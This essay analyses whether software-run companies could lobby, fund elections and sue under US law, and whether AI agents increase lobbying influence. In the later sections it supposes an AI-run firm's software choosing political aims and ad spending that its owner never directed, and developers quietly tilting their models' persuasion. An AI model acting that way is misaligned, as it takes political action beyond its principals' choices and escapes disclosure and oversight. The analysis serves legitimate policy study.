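In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a widget maker called Personless Corporation, which bought back all its shares, dismissed its employees and handed its management to computers (Reyes 2021, *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*). Dan-Cohen thought this changed little in law, since the company could still enforce its contracts. In his example, the company also kept supporting political candidates who favored its business.

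Delaware's corporation statute would now get in the way, because directors must be natural persons and a corporation can't redeem its last voting share. Bayern (2014), a law professor, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC) instead. An LLC protects its owners, called members, from its debts as a corporation does, but lets them arrange its management in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

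1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that runs the software and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves a company with no members.

The software has legal effect because the parties agreed to follow it, as a published interest rate does in a mortgage. It doesn't become a member or a manager. Companies already let software bind them this way. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern mentions a colleague whose pay rise came through a bulk computer process. The employer owed him the money, though possibly no human knew the amount.

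The company could then own a house, sign contracts and sue. It would still be subject to regulation, and a state could still dissolve it. Bayern limits his claim to these ordinary capacities and treats constitutional rights as a separate matter, so his argument doesn't show that the company could claim a right to spend on elections.

### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that courts would not let the company survive the founder's departure, and Bayern wrote his 2019 essay as a reply. One of Scherer's arguments is that a company that loses its last member would no longer meet the statutory definition of an LLC, which in New York, for example, is an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time with no members.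 Virginia's statute and the uniform act that many states have copied also let people form an LLC before it has any members.

Those provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a buyer needs one. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely, but he argues only that legislators knew a company could exist without members and accepted it.

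The uniform act also dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern replies that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change, and the official comment to the act supports him. Even if he were wrong, dissolution would only start a winding-up period, in which the company still exists and can sue and pay debts. Winding up could take years, and people who were never members could manage it. But the company is supposed to be finishing its affairs during that time, so it would have trouble justifying a new lobbying campaign.

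Scherer objects more broadly that a court would find the whole arrangement absurd. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that no human owns the company. A court that declared the company void would have to decide who gets the house, and it isn't clear that the neighbors have suffered any wrong they could sue over. Bayern adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious loophole too.

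The example shows why a judge would hesitate to reverse old transactions, but she could leave the sale alone and still order the company to wind up. Political activity would also attract challengers with better standing than the neighbors. In Delaware, for instance, the Attorney General can ask a court to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers.

Bayern proposes two fallback methods in case courts require an LLC to have members. In one, a founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. The other keeps human members but gives them no practical power. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 of them to always vote no, though 11 refusals would be enough. In a shorter piece, Bayern (2019) asks what real difference there is between an LLC with no members and one with thousands who can act only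 unanimously.

Bayern seems to have the stronger argument on the wording of the statutes, especially about the 90 days. He told Cambridge University Press that his methods already work without legal reform, though he added that everything in law is open to dispute. It is uncertain whether judges would follow the wording, because these are scholars' arguments rather than court rulings. Bayern also accepts that legislators could change the statutes at any time.

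However, one state allowing ownerless LLCs might be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, which lets an Ohio business use Delaware's corporate law, courts in other states would probably accept an ownerless LLC that was valid where it was formed.

### What LoPucki fears

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts much of Bayern's legal argument and is alarmed by it. In a *Daily Journal* column, he wrote that legal scholars agree anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation, which overlooks Scherer. *Algorithmic Entities* claims that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs, and that an entity can escape a strict regulator by moving. LoPucki expects such companies to do best at crime and terrorism, where it helps to have no human to arrest and a company gives the software an identity to hide behind.

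LoPucki's introduction, excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, lists the rights an algorithm would gain by controlling a company. These include the rights to own property, hire a lawyer and speak freely, "and perhaps even to spend money on political campaigns". The algorithm could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. His "perhaps" is justified. An algorithm that controls a company can use whatever rights the company has, but it isn't clear that a company with no humans behind it would have all the rights of an ordinary one.

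### The A-corp

Salib, the law professor who argues that AI output isn't protected speech, co-wrote *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). The paper proposes a new kind of company run by AI systems, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, partly to prevent the anonymity that LoPucki fears. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

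AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may not know which of them did what. Under the proposal, which addresses this problem, each A-corp would have a digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Only acts with the certificate would count as the company's, and they would be traceable to the owner.

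Arbel and colleagues also expect the need for money to restrain a company's managers. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, so a manager that controls an A-corp's assets has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid lawsuits that would use up those assets. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money. This reasoning works best for harms that lead to damages. An A-corp that spent money on getting a safety rule repealed would be breaking no law and might save far more than it spent.

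No American state has created the A-corp, and Arbel and colleagues think the law would have to mandate it because voluntary adoption would not be enough. If a state did create it, the certificate would help officials find out who was behind a political message, provided the law required the company to attach the certificate to emails to legislators as well as to contracts.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

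Some legislators want to settle the matter by declaring that AI can't be a legal person. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols had to replace her first draft within days because it denied personhood to all "animals", which arguably included humans, and had no exception for companies. The final law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, but preserves the status of any corporation or other legal entity that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022.

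Utah's more precise 2024 law bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. It defines personhood to cover the rights and duties of companies as well as those of humans, so a Utah court can't treat an AI system as either a human or a corporate person.

SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* counts North Dakota as a third state, but Liebman shows this is wrong. A bill there began as a ban on personhood for AI, and even for corporations, but the legislature replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". SAN also reports bills in Oklahoma and Ohio. The Oklahoma sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for accidents.

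These laws suit Maynard's purpose well, because a software maker can't tell an injured person to sue the software instead. They do much less to keep AI out of companies. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) quotes an email in which Nichols said she feared giving machines "the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts". But if software runs an Idaho LLC, the LLC is still the legal person that signs contracts and sues. Nothing in Idaho's text forbids a company to follow a program's decisions, and the clause that preserves companies makes no exception based on how they decide.

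This is a reading of the text, not a court's ruling. A Utah judge might decide that enforcing an operating agreement that requires a company to follow software's decisions amounts to recognising the software as a person. That would be a strained reading for an AI-run firm with human owners, since the owners chose the arrangement and can end it. It would be more plausible for an ownerless entity, which has only the software's decisions to act on. In Idaho, an opponent could also argue that the state didn't recognise memberless companies before July 2022. Law professor Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, thinks Idaho's ban already conflicts with the legal status of corporations that AI operates, and she wants the state to repeal the ban.

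### Lobbying by software

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires reports only where there is a "lobbyist". A lobbyist is an individual whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and preparation count towards the 20 percent. A lobbying firm needn't register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and a company with its own lobbyists needn't register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying.

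The Act doesn't define "individual", but courts usually read the word in federal statutes to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system couldn't be an inventor because the patent statute requires an inventor to be an individual. If courts read the lobbying law the same way, software can't be a lobbyist. Software may still contact officials, but nobody has to report those contacts unless a human qualifies as a lobbyist. Courts don't seem to have tested this reading, but the rest of this analysis applies it.

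Suppose an employee of a human-run firm spends 120 of her 500 working hours in a quarter on lobbying, or 24 percent. If AI tools take over her research and drafting, she may need only 80 hours, or 16 percent, and she no longer counts as a lobbyist. If the firm has no other lobbyist, it can stop registering, although officials receive the same messages as before.

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant chain spends ten minutes having an AI agent try to get a federal bill on delivery fees amended, and the agent emails forty congressional aides. One could attribute the emails to the agent, in which case no individual made the contacts. One could also attribute them to the owner, as the tribunal attributed the chatbot's statements to Air Canada, but her ten minutes fall far below the 20 percent test. A company that sold her the agent would count as a lobbying firm only if it had a human employee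 who was a lobbyist.

An AI-run firm with human owners employs no lobbyist if its own software does all the lobbying. Under the statute's wording, it could then spend $1 million a quarter on lobbying without having to register. It can also hire a human lobbying firm, which must register and name its client once the fees pass the threshold. The filing would also give the client's business but need not mention that AI systems manage the client.

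The Act lets any "person or entity" be a client, and its list of entities includes companies, so an ownerless LLC could hire lobbyists if it legally exists. LoPucki notes that by 2014 some online businesses were already operating independently of their owners, taking payment in digital currencies and contracting with people for offline work.

Hiring a human lobbyist would be more useful to an AI-run firm than sending its own emails, because she already has relationships with committee staff. She would also be legally required to report the work. Disclosure is weakest when software contacts officials directly, and Congress could fix that by defining lobbying by a client's spending instead of a person's time.

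### Giving money to candidates

Federal campaign finance law defines a "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, unions and "any other organization or group of persons". The definition doesn't list software, but it covers a company run by software, which is subject to the same limits as any other company.

When an AI agent acting for a human client pays a campaign from her account, the gift is most naturally treated as hers and counts towards her contribution limit. If the agent split a larger sum among other people's accounts to get around the limit, she could be liable under the ban on giving in another person's name.

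A corporation can't give its own money to a federal candidate, whether humans or AI run it, and neither can an AI-run firm that has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. Such firms may set up a PAC, but the PAC may regularly solicit only the company's shareholders, its managers and their families. An AI-run firm with one owner and no human managers would therefore have almost nobody to ask for donations.

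The FEC generally treats other LLCs as partnerships, so a gift from one counts against both the LLC's limit and its members' limits. A $3,000 gift from an LLC with two equal members also counts as $1,500 from each member. A member who lets software decide on the LLC's gifts could therefore exceed her limit without knowing it.

An LLC that gives to a candidate must tell the campaign how to attribute the money to its members. An ownerless LLC has no members, so it probably can't give to a candidate at all, though the FEC wrote the rule without such companies in mind. Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other would have the same problem, because each one's gift would be attributed to the other. But a super PAC could accept money today from an AI-run firm with human owners.

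### Who is a foreign national?

Foreign nationals may not spend money on elections, and the FEC's rules also forbid them to take part, even indirectly, in another organisation's decisions about such spending. The American subsidiary of a foreign company can therefore spend only if Americans make the decisions and the money comes from its American business.

An AI system is not a foreign national under the statute, which covers foreign governments, parties, organisations and individuals, but foreign nationals may train, own or instruct one. If the American directors of a human-run firm adopt an advertising plan drafted by a Chinese company's model, the directors have made the decision, and the developer of a general-purpose tool has hardly participated in it. The case of an AI agent acting for a foreign client is also easy, because the client can't do through software what the statute forbids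 her to do herself.

The rule is much harder to apply to an AI-run firm. A foreign owner who tells the software to support certain candidates has plainly directed the spending. But if she tells it only to maximise profits, and it decides by itself to buy campaign advertisements, neither a foreign national nor an American chose the candidate. The firm then can't show, as foreign subsidiaries do, that Americans made the decision. The FEC might treat her general instruction as indirect participation, or it might conclude that the rule requires a foreign decision-maker and there was none. Giving an American real authority to refuse the spending would remove most of the doubt.

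If the firm has no owner, the foreign national might be a founder who left years ago. If the operating agreement includes his instruction to support a political party, he arguably still directs the spending, though the FEC might have nobody within reach to fine except the company. A developer who trained a model to favor some candidates would pose a similar problem, and the training would be much harder to prove than a written instruction.

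### Spending independently, and the right to do so

Federal law has no special rule for AI-run companies that buy their own campaign advertisements, so they may do so on the same terms as any other company. They must certify to the FEC, under penalty of perjury, that they didn't coordinate with a candidate. Software can't commit perjury, so in practice a human would have to sign the certification, even though she may not have followed the decisions behind it.

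The company would need a constitutional right only if a legislature tried to stop it. *Citizens United* rejected limits on political speech based on the speaker's corporate identity. A law that barred AI-run firms with human owners, but not other companies, from buying advertisements would be open to the same objection. The owners could also argue that they chose the software as other owners choose a chief executive. The Hawaii and Montana laws don't single out AI-run firms.

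Courts have more room to uphold a ban on spending by ownerless entities. The Supreme Court has usually extended rights to corporations because of the people in them, and an ownerless entity would have none. Justice Barrett, writing only for herself in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, raised the related question of whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. She did not answer it.

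The ban on election spending by foreign nationals also shows that the speaker's identity can still matter. In *Bluman v. FEC*, two foreigners living and working lawfully in the United States wanted to spend money on elections. A federal court ruled against them in 2011, reasoning that the government may bar people outside the political community from taking part in self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. A legislature could argue that a company with no humans in it is also outside the political community.

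The company's lawyers could reply that voters have a right to hear its advertisements whoever pays for them, as Character.AI argued about its chatbot's output. They might also point to Bayern's thousand strangers as members on whose behalf the company could claim rights. A court would probably not be persuaded if it looked at what those members could actually do.

### Going to court

Any company can challenge a regulation that harms it, whether its managers are humans or AIs. But the Supreme Court has said that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, and courts generally apply the same rule to LLCs. An AI-run firm would therefore have to hire a human lawyer, who would need to know whose instructions to follow. If the firm has owners, they can tell her. When an AI agent acts for a human client, any lawsuit would be the client's, because the agent can't be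 a party.

An ownerless company would take a greater risk by suing than by staying out of court. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer with power only to answer lawsuits, since a company that ignores one loses by default. To challenge a state's AI law, the company would need a lawyer with wider authority. Operating agreements are normally private, but the state could demand the company's during the case and then argue that the company had dissolved when its founder left. As a defendant, the state wouldn't need standing to make that argument, which the neighbors in Bayern's story may have lacked.

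### No documented case so far

No published account seems to describe an AI-run firm or an ownerless entity lobbying, paying for election advertising or challenging a regulation on its own behalf. AI systems have done things that need some of the same skills. Arbel and colleagues mention a group of AI systems that planned and hosted a live event, but humans had set them the task.

The nearest precedent in politics comes from cryptocurrency. In 2021, holders of the tokens that govern Uniswap, an exchange that runs on code, voted to give about $20 million in tokens to a new group, the DeFi Education Fund. The fund has since lobbied in Washington and sued the Securities and Exchange Commission. Software held the money and carried out the vote, but people proposed the gift, voted for it and now run the fund.

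## Whether AI agents would increase the scale of influence

People already use AI for much of a lobbyist's work, though no AI-run firm seems to have lobbied for itself. Whether AI gives its users more influence depends on what limited their influence before. A company that couldn't afford to have staff read every bill gains a lot when AI can read them for almost nothing, but a company that couldn't get a meeting with a committee chair gains very little.

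### Six inputs

| Input | What AI makes cheaper | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reading every bill and proposed rule | Plans that legislators haven't published |
| Drafting | Amendments, cost estimates, legal arguments | A legislator willing to introduce the text |
| Producing messages | Thousands of differently worded letters | Real people who will put their names to them |
| Persuading | Long conversations full of facts | The listener's time |
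| Access | Preparation for a meeting | The meeting, and the trust that leads to it |
| Money | Fundraising appeals, and work that firms used to pay staff to do | Large donors, and room under the legal limits on gifts to candidates |

### Reading and drafting

A company has to know about a bill before it can influence it, and the cost of paying people to watch Congress is probably one reason nine in ten listed American firms don't lobby the federal government. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested whether a language model could do this job. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from the time of the first ChatGPT, a bill's title and summary and a company's description of its business, and asked it whether the bill was relevant to the company.

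The model was right on 75.1 percent of 485 pairs of bills and companies. Always answering "no" would have given the right answer for 70.9 percent, so the model got about 20 more pairs right than that. The previous version of the model was right on 52.2 percent.

Nay also had the model write to the sponsors of the bills it judged relevant. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes warmly supported a bill requiring Medicare to negotiate drug prices, which a drug company would normally oppose. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The next letter asked the government to consider research and marketing costs when negotiating prices. A human lobbyist might well have written the same letter, also concealing the profit motive.

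These results are now mainly of historical interest. Nay used summaries partly because processing full bills cost more, but current models can easily read a whole bill alongside a company's annual report. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) reports that by 2025 every leading AI company had an agent that could search the web and research a topic at length. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites a survey in which most American political consulting firms said they regularly used AI.

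Cheap drafting probably matters least to the largest companies. Citigroup could easily afford to write two paragraphs about swaps, but it needed a House committee willing to copy them. A small trade association that could never afford a lawyer to draft an amendment gains much more.

### Letters that legislators answer

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would mistake machine-written letters for letters from constituents. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model used these as examples to write more. Kreps and Kriner then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, and counted the replies.

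Legislators answered the machine-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the human-written ones. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about 4 points lower for the machine-written letters. A few legislators noticed mistakes, such as a woman named Rebecca describing herself as a single father.

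A reply shows that an office thought a real constituent might have written, but not that the legislator's vote changed. Kreps and Kriner also explain why the effect may not last. Politicians learn from letters because they take effort to write, and many letters on one subject suggest that many people care about it. Once legislators know that a program can write them all, they will learn less from any letter, including the genuine ones.

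### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the shift in participants' ratings with that of a group who had chatted about something non-political.

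AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could study how the AI had argued, but the AI systems still shifted opinion more.

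The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote almost 300 words at once. Without these limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

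These results bear more directly on campaigns aimed at the public than on lobbying. The participants were paid British volunteers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would spend with a stranger's chatbot. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). Congressional staff who work on a bill know far more about it than either group, and the other side's lobbyists will have briefed them too. Lobbyists also work mostly with allies, who need help more than persuasion.

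In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A ballot campaign like the one for Proposition 22 wouldn't need the effect to last for months, because it could hold the conversations in the week before the vote.

### Comments by the thousand

Campaigns could send officials almost unlimited messages before language models existed, because a simple program can submit the same text a million times. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. Kreps and Kriner report that an organized campaign against the rules produced more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported the rules submitted 7 million with a script. Only 6 percent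 of the 21.7 million comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot.

New York's Attorney General later fined companies that had helped broadband providers submit comments in the names of fake and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The commission repealed the rules, but it had announced its plan before the comments arrived, so the comments probably didn't affect the decision.

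Britain had a similar case in October 2023, when the government consulted the public on new tobacco and vaping restrictions. The health department received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 as fraudulent. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that the fake responses came in bursts from a small group of internet addresses and that much of their wording was identical. All but two of the fake responses chose the same option opposing restrictions on disposable vapes.

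UK officials excluded some responses to a consultation on tobacco and vapes. Of the responses they counted, 79.6 percent supported restrictions, compared with about 19 percent of all responses. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead in 2025. Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath couldn't establish who had organised the campaign behind the excluded responses, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). The identical wording of those responses suggests a simpler program than the AI that headlines blamed, since a language model could have worded each one differently.

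The case closest to successful AI-assisted influence on a regulator comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the region's air pollution agency voted seven to five to reject rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although an agenda item usually drew fewer than half a dozen comments.

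The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the senders to check whether the messages were genuine. Only five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they might have forgotten.

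It isn't clear how much AI contributed. The chief executive said the company hadn't used AI to write these letters, though clients used that feature in other campaigns. He also said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4 percent of them agreed to send a message, which is a plausible rate for real people offered a prewritten letter. The three denials suggest that some letters were forged, but five replies are too few to estimate how many.

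It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, quotes Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, as saying that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But Klink said this in a sponsored interview with a trade publication, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and one board member who voted against them cited the cost to households. Still, one changed vote would have made it a tie, so even a small effect could have mattered.

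Nobody has said who paid for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's main gas utility, which opposed the rules. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar campaigns in the Bay Area and in North Carolina, where residents disowned messages sent in their names, and calls for criminal investigations.

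### Access and money

If easily produced messages lead officials to distrust emails, a phone call from someone they know would count for more. That could help firms that already have good connections, because everyone else's letters would count for less. A lobbyist whom committee staff trust could also use AI to prepare briefings for 30 offices instead of ten, and each office would still be dealing with a person it knows. AI would then increase the access of people who already have it, but would not give access to others.

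Some organisations are trying to influence legislators without having access to them. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology firm that had built a network of AI-generated online personas to study people and adapt its propaganda to them. One file listed 117 members of Congress as targets. The documents show what the firm wanted to do, or wanted its customers to believe it could do, but not whether it changed any member's mind.

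Nay observed that campaign donations probably influence legislators more than any letter. AI can't create a donor as rich as Elon Musk, but it may persuade ordinary people to give more. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. People may give less to a political committee, or when the money isn't a bonus they have just received.

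### A model of the contest

Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there was so little money in politics, devised a simple model that can help estimate how much a side's chance of winning a dispute improves if it can lobby more cheaply. In the model, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Suppose a rule is worth V to each side. Side 1 makes an effort of x₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, and side 2 makes an effort of x₂ at a cost of c₂ per unit. Side 1 can then expect to gain

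V × x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁.

Each side adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth:

V × x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ for side 1, and V × x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂ for side 2.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₁ ÷ x₂ = c₂ ÷ c₁. Side 1's chance of winning is therefore c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), and the value of the rule doesn't affect it.

For example, suppose the rule is worth $4 million to each side and effort is measured in well-researched briefings, which cost $1,000 each without AI and $100 each with it.

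| Who uses AI | Briefings from side 1 | Briefings from side 2 | Each side spends | Side 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| Side 1 only | about 3,300 | about 330 | about $330,000 | 91% |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |

When only side 1 has AI, both sides spend less. Side 2 cuts back because its briefings achieve little against so many from side 1, which then needs fewer to stay ahead. Anyone measuring influence by lobbying expenditure would see a two-thirds fall just as one side became dominant. When both sides have AI, neither gains anything, but officials receive ten times as many briefings.

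The model simplifies a lot, most importantly by assuming that AI cuts the cost of every kind of effort. If research and writing make up a fifth of a campaign's cost, and access and relationships make up the rest, making research and writing ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 18 percent. If only side 1 gets that saving, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 percent.

It also assumes that officials weigh every briefing equally, however many they receive. If each extra briefing counts for less, so that a side's chance depends on the square root of its effort, the full tenfold advantage gives side 1 a 76 percent chance of winning instead of 91 percent.

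Lobbying also affects outcomes much less in practice than in the model, where a side with no opponent always wins. In Kang's estimates, even heavy unopposed lobbying barely raises an energy proposal's chance of passing. If the contest could move that chance by only one percentage point in total, raising side 1's share of the point from 50 to 91 percent would improve its chance of winning by 0.41 points. The average proposal is worth $802 million to Kang's coal coalition, so even that small gain would be worth about $3.3 million.

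Finally, the model has two organised sides with equal stakes and a neutral judge. In real disputes over regulation, the customers who pay for a rule are often not organised, and the side defending existing law has an advantage.

### Would scale become influence?

Several people who study politics doubt that more effort will lead to more influence, partly because officials can ignore the number of messages they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They add that only a few comments in a large batch contain anything useful for improving the rule. They count an average of 1.52 million published comments a year on federal rules from 2016 to 2025, up from about 279,000 a year in the previous eight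 years. The growth began before the current language models, so AI can't explain all of it.

Headline totals can also be wrong. News reports said a 2026 proposal on federal grants had attracted 500,000 comments, but the true figure was probably closer to the roughly 50,000 already published. presentofcoding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* explains that the official website's counter was easy to inflate until recently. Tech Policy Press sorted a similar number of comments on the proposal and found that only about 16 percent were form letters. But nearly nine in ten supportive comments came from an organised campaign, so an official who read only the totals would have missed how little unprompted support the proposal had.

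Southern California is a partial answer to this, because a part-time board that regularly hears from a handful of people is easier to impress than a federal agency. Scale could also matter without anyone counting messages, because a court may strike down a federal rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. An AI agent could write several hundred distinct technical objections, each serious enough to need an answer, and delay the rule by months. This seems to be conjecture so far. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked the public in October 2026 how agencies should process comments.

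Agencies may also detect the messages, as the British health department did. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that software could identify machine-written text with close to 90 percent accuracy. But suppose people wrote 9,000 of 10,000 comments and a program wrote the other 1,000. Software that is right 90 percent of the time about each kind would flag 900 of each, so half of the flagged comments would have been written by people.

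Detecting AI-written text would also not show whether a comment is genuine, because many people use AI to write down what they honestly think. Schneier cites an estimate that about one in five complaints to the federal consumer finance agency in 2024 were written with help from AI. An agency needs to know whether a comment expresses a real person's views. It can check by asking that person, but every extra check discourages some genuine participants.

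Lazar and Cuéllar give the strongest reason to expect little change, at least in elections. If a tool gives one side an unfair advantage in one election, the other side will have it by the next, as in the last row of the table. They add that it is very hard to change people's votes, and that predictions that AI-generated content would bring down democracies have so far mostly not come true. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes much of the alarm about AI and elections as the latest in a long series of panics over new technology.

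Both sides appear to be adopting AI tools. Schneier lists AI products for Democratic and Republican campaigns, trade unions that use AI to sort members' emails, and Resistbot, a chatbot that has helped about ten million Americans write to their representatives.

But the rival needs to catch up before the vote, and a temporary lead can have lasting effects on legislation. An industry with better tools for one session of Congress can win a tax break and then only have to defend it for years afterward. Elections are also the wrong comparison for much of what companies want, such as changes to the rules on shareholder lawsuits or swaps, because few voters follow those issues.

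More hopefully, AI could organise people who have never had lobbyists. Nay thought that lower costs might help non-profits and individual citizens more than rich organisations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts that agents will act politically for anyone who can give them an instruction. This would address the problem Olson identified. A customer who loses $5 a year to an import quota won't spend an evening fighting it, but she might let an agent do so if it took none of her time. She would still have to learn about the quota, or trust the agent to decide that it was worth fighting, whereas the oil refiners who gain millions from the quota already know about it.

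Legislators can use AI too. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust by making the replies more personal. AI may have a more important effect on drafting. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbying is a subsidy to overworked offices, the subsidy is less useful to an office that can produce its own bill and cost estimate in an afternoon. State legislators with few staff would benefit most. This argument applies mainly to writing and research, since an agent in a senator's office still can't determine what a new standard would cost a particular factory unless the company provides the figures.

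The evidence suggests that AI will increase the amount of lobbying much more than it changes who wins, except where one side gets the tools first, nobody organises the other side, or officials mistake the volume of lobbying for public opinion.

### Whose aims would the agents pursue?

In all of these experiments, a person chose the goal. Nay told the model which company it worked for, and Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems which position to argue. As far as anyone knows, people also organised the comment campaigns, although no one has identified the organiser of the British one.

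Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task autonomy from role autonomy. An agent with task autonomy can finish a job without supervision, while an agent with role autonomy also decides which jobs to do. In their analysis, they assume agents have a lot of task autonomy and little role autonomy. Such agents would pursue their users' political aims faster and more cheaply but wouldn't add any of their own.

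An AI-run firm blurs this distinction. Suppose its owner tells the software only to maximise profits. The software identifies a state fee that costs the firm $2 million a year, estimates that $50,000 of lobbying has a one in ten chance of removing it, and starts to lobby. The owner never chose that political aim, though it follows from the goal she set. Nobody seems to have documented a case, but it would require only ordinary profit-seeking and the ability to compare expected costs and gains.

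A model's developer may also affect what the model argues for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will support. Several of these companies lobby on AI legislation. If a company's model wrote slightly weaker letters for a bill like SB 53 than against it, few users would notice. There is no evidence that any company has done this. Outsiders could test for it by asking the same model for letters on both sides and having readers compare them.

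Nay was more worried about a slow drift that nobody intends. The first Alkermes letter is a small example, in which the model supported a bill that its client had reason to oppose. A weak model and a vague instruction are enough to explain that letter. But if thousands of firms let the same model write to Congress with little supervision, its tendencies could push all their letters in one direction, and legislators might mistake the result for the opinion of business. Nobody has measured such a drift in real lobbying, so this is still conjecture.

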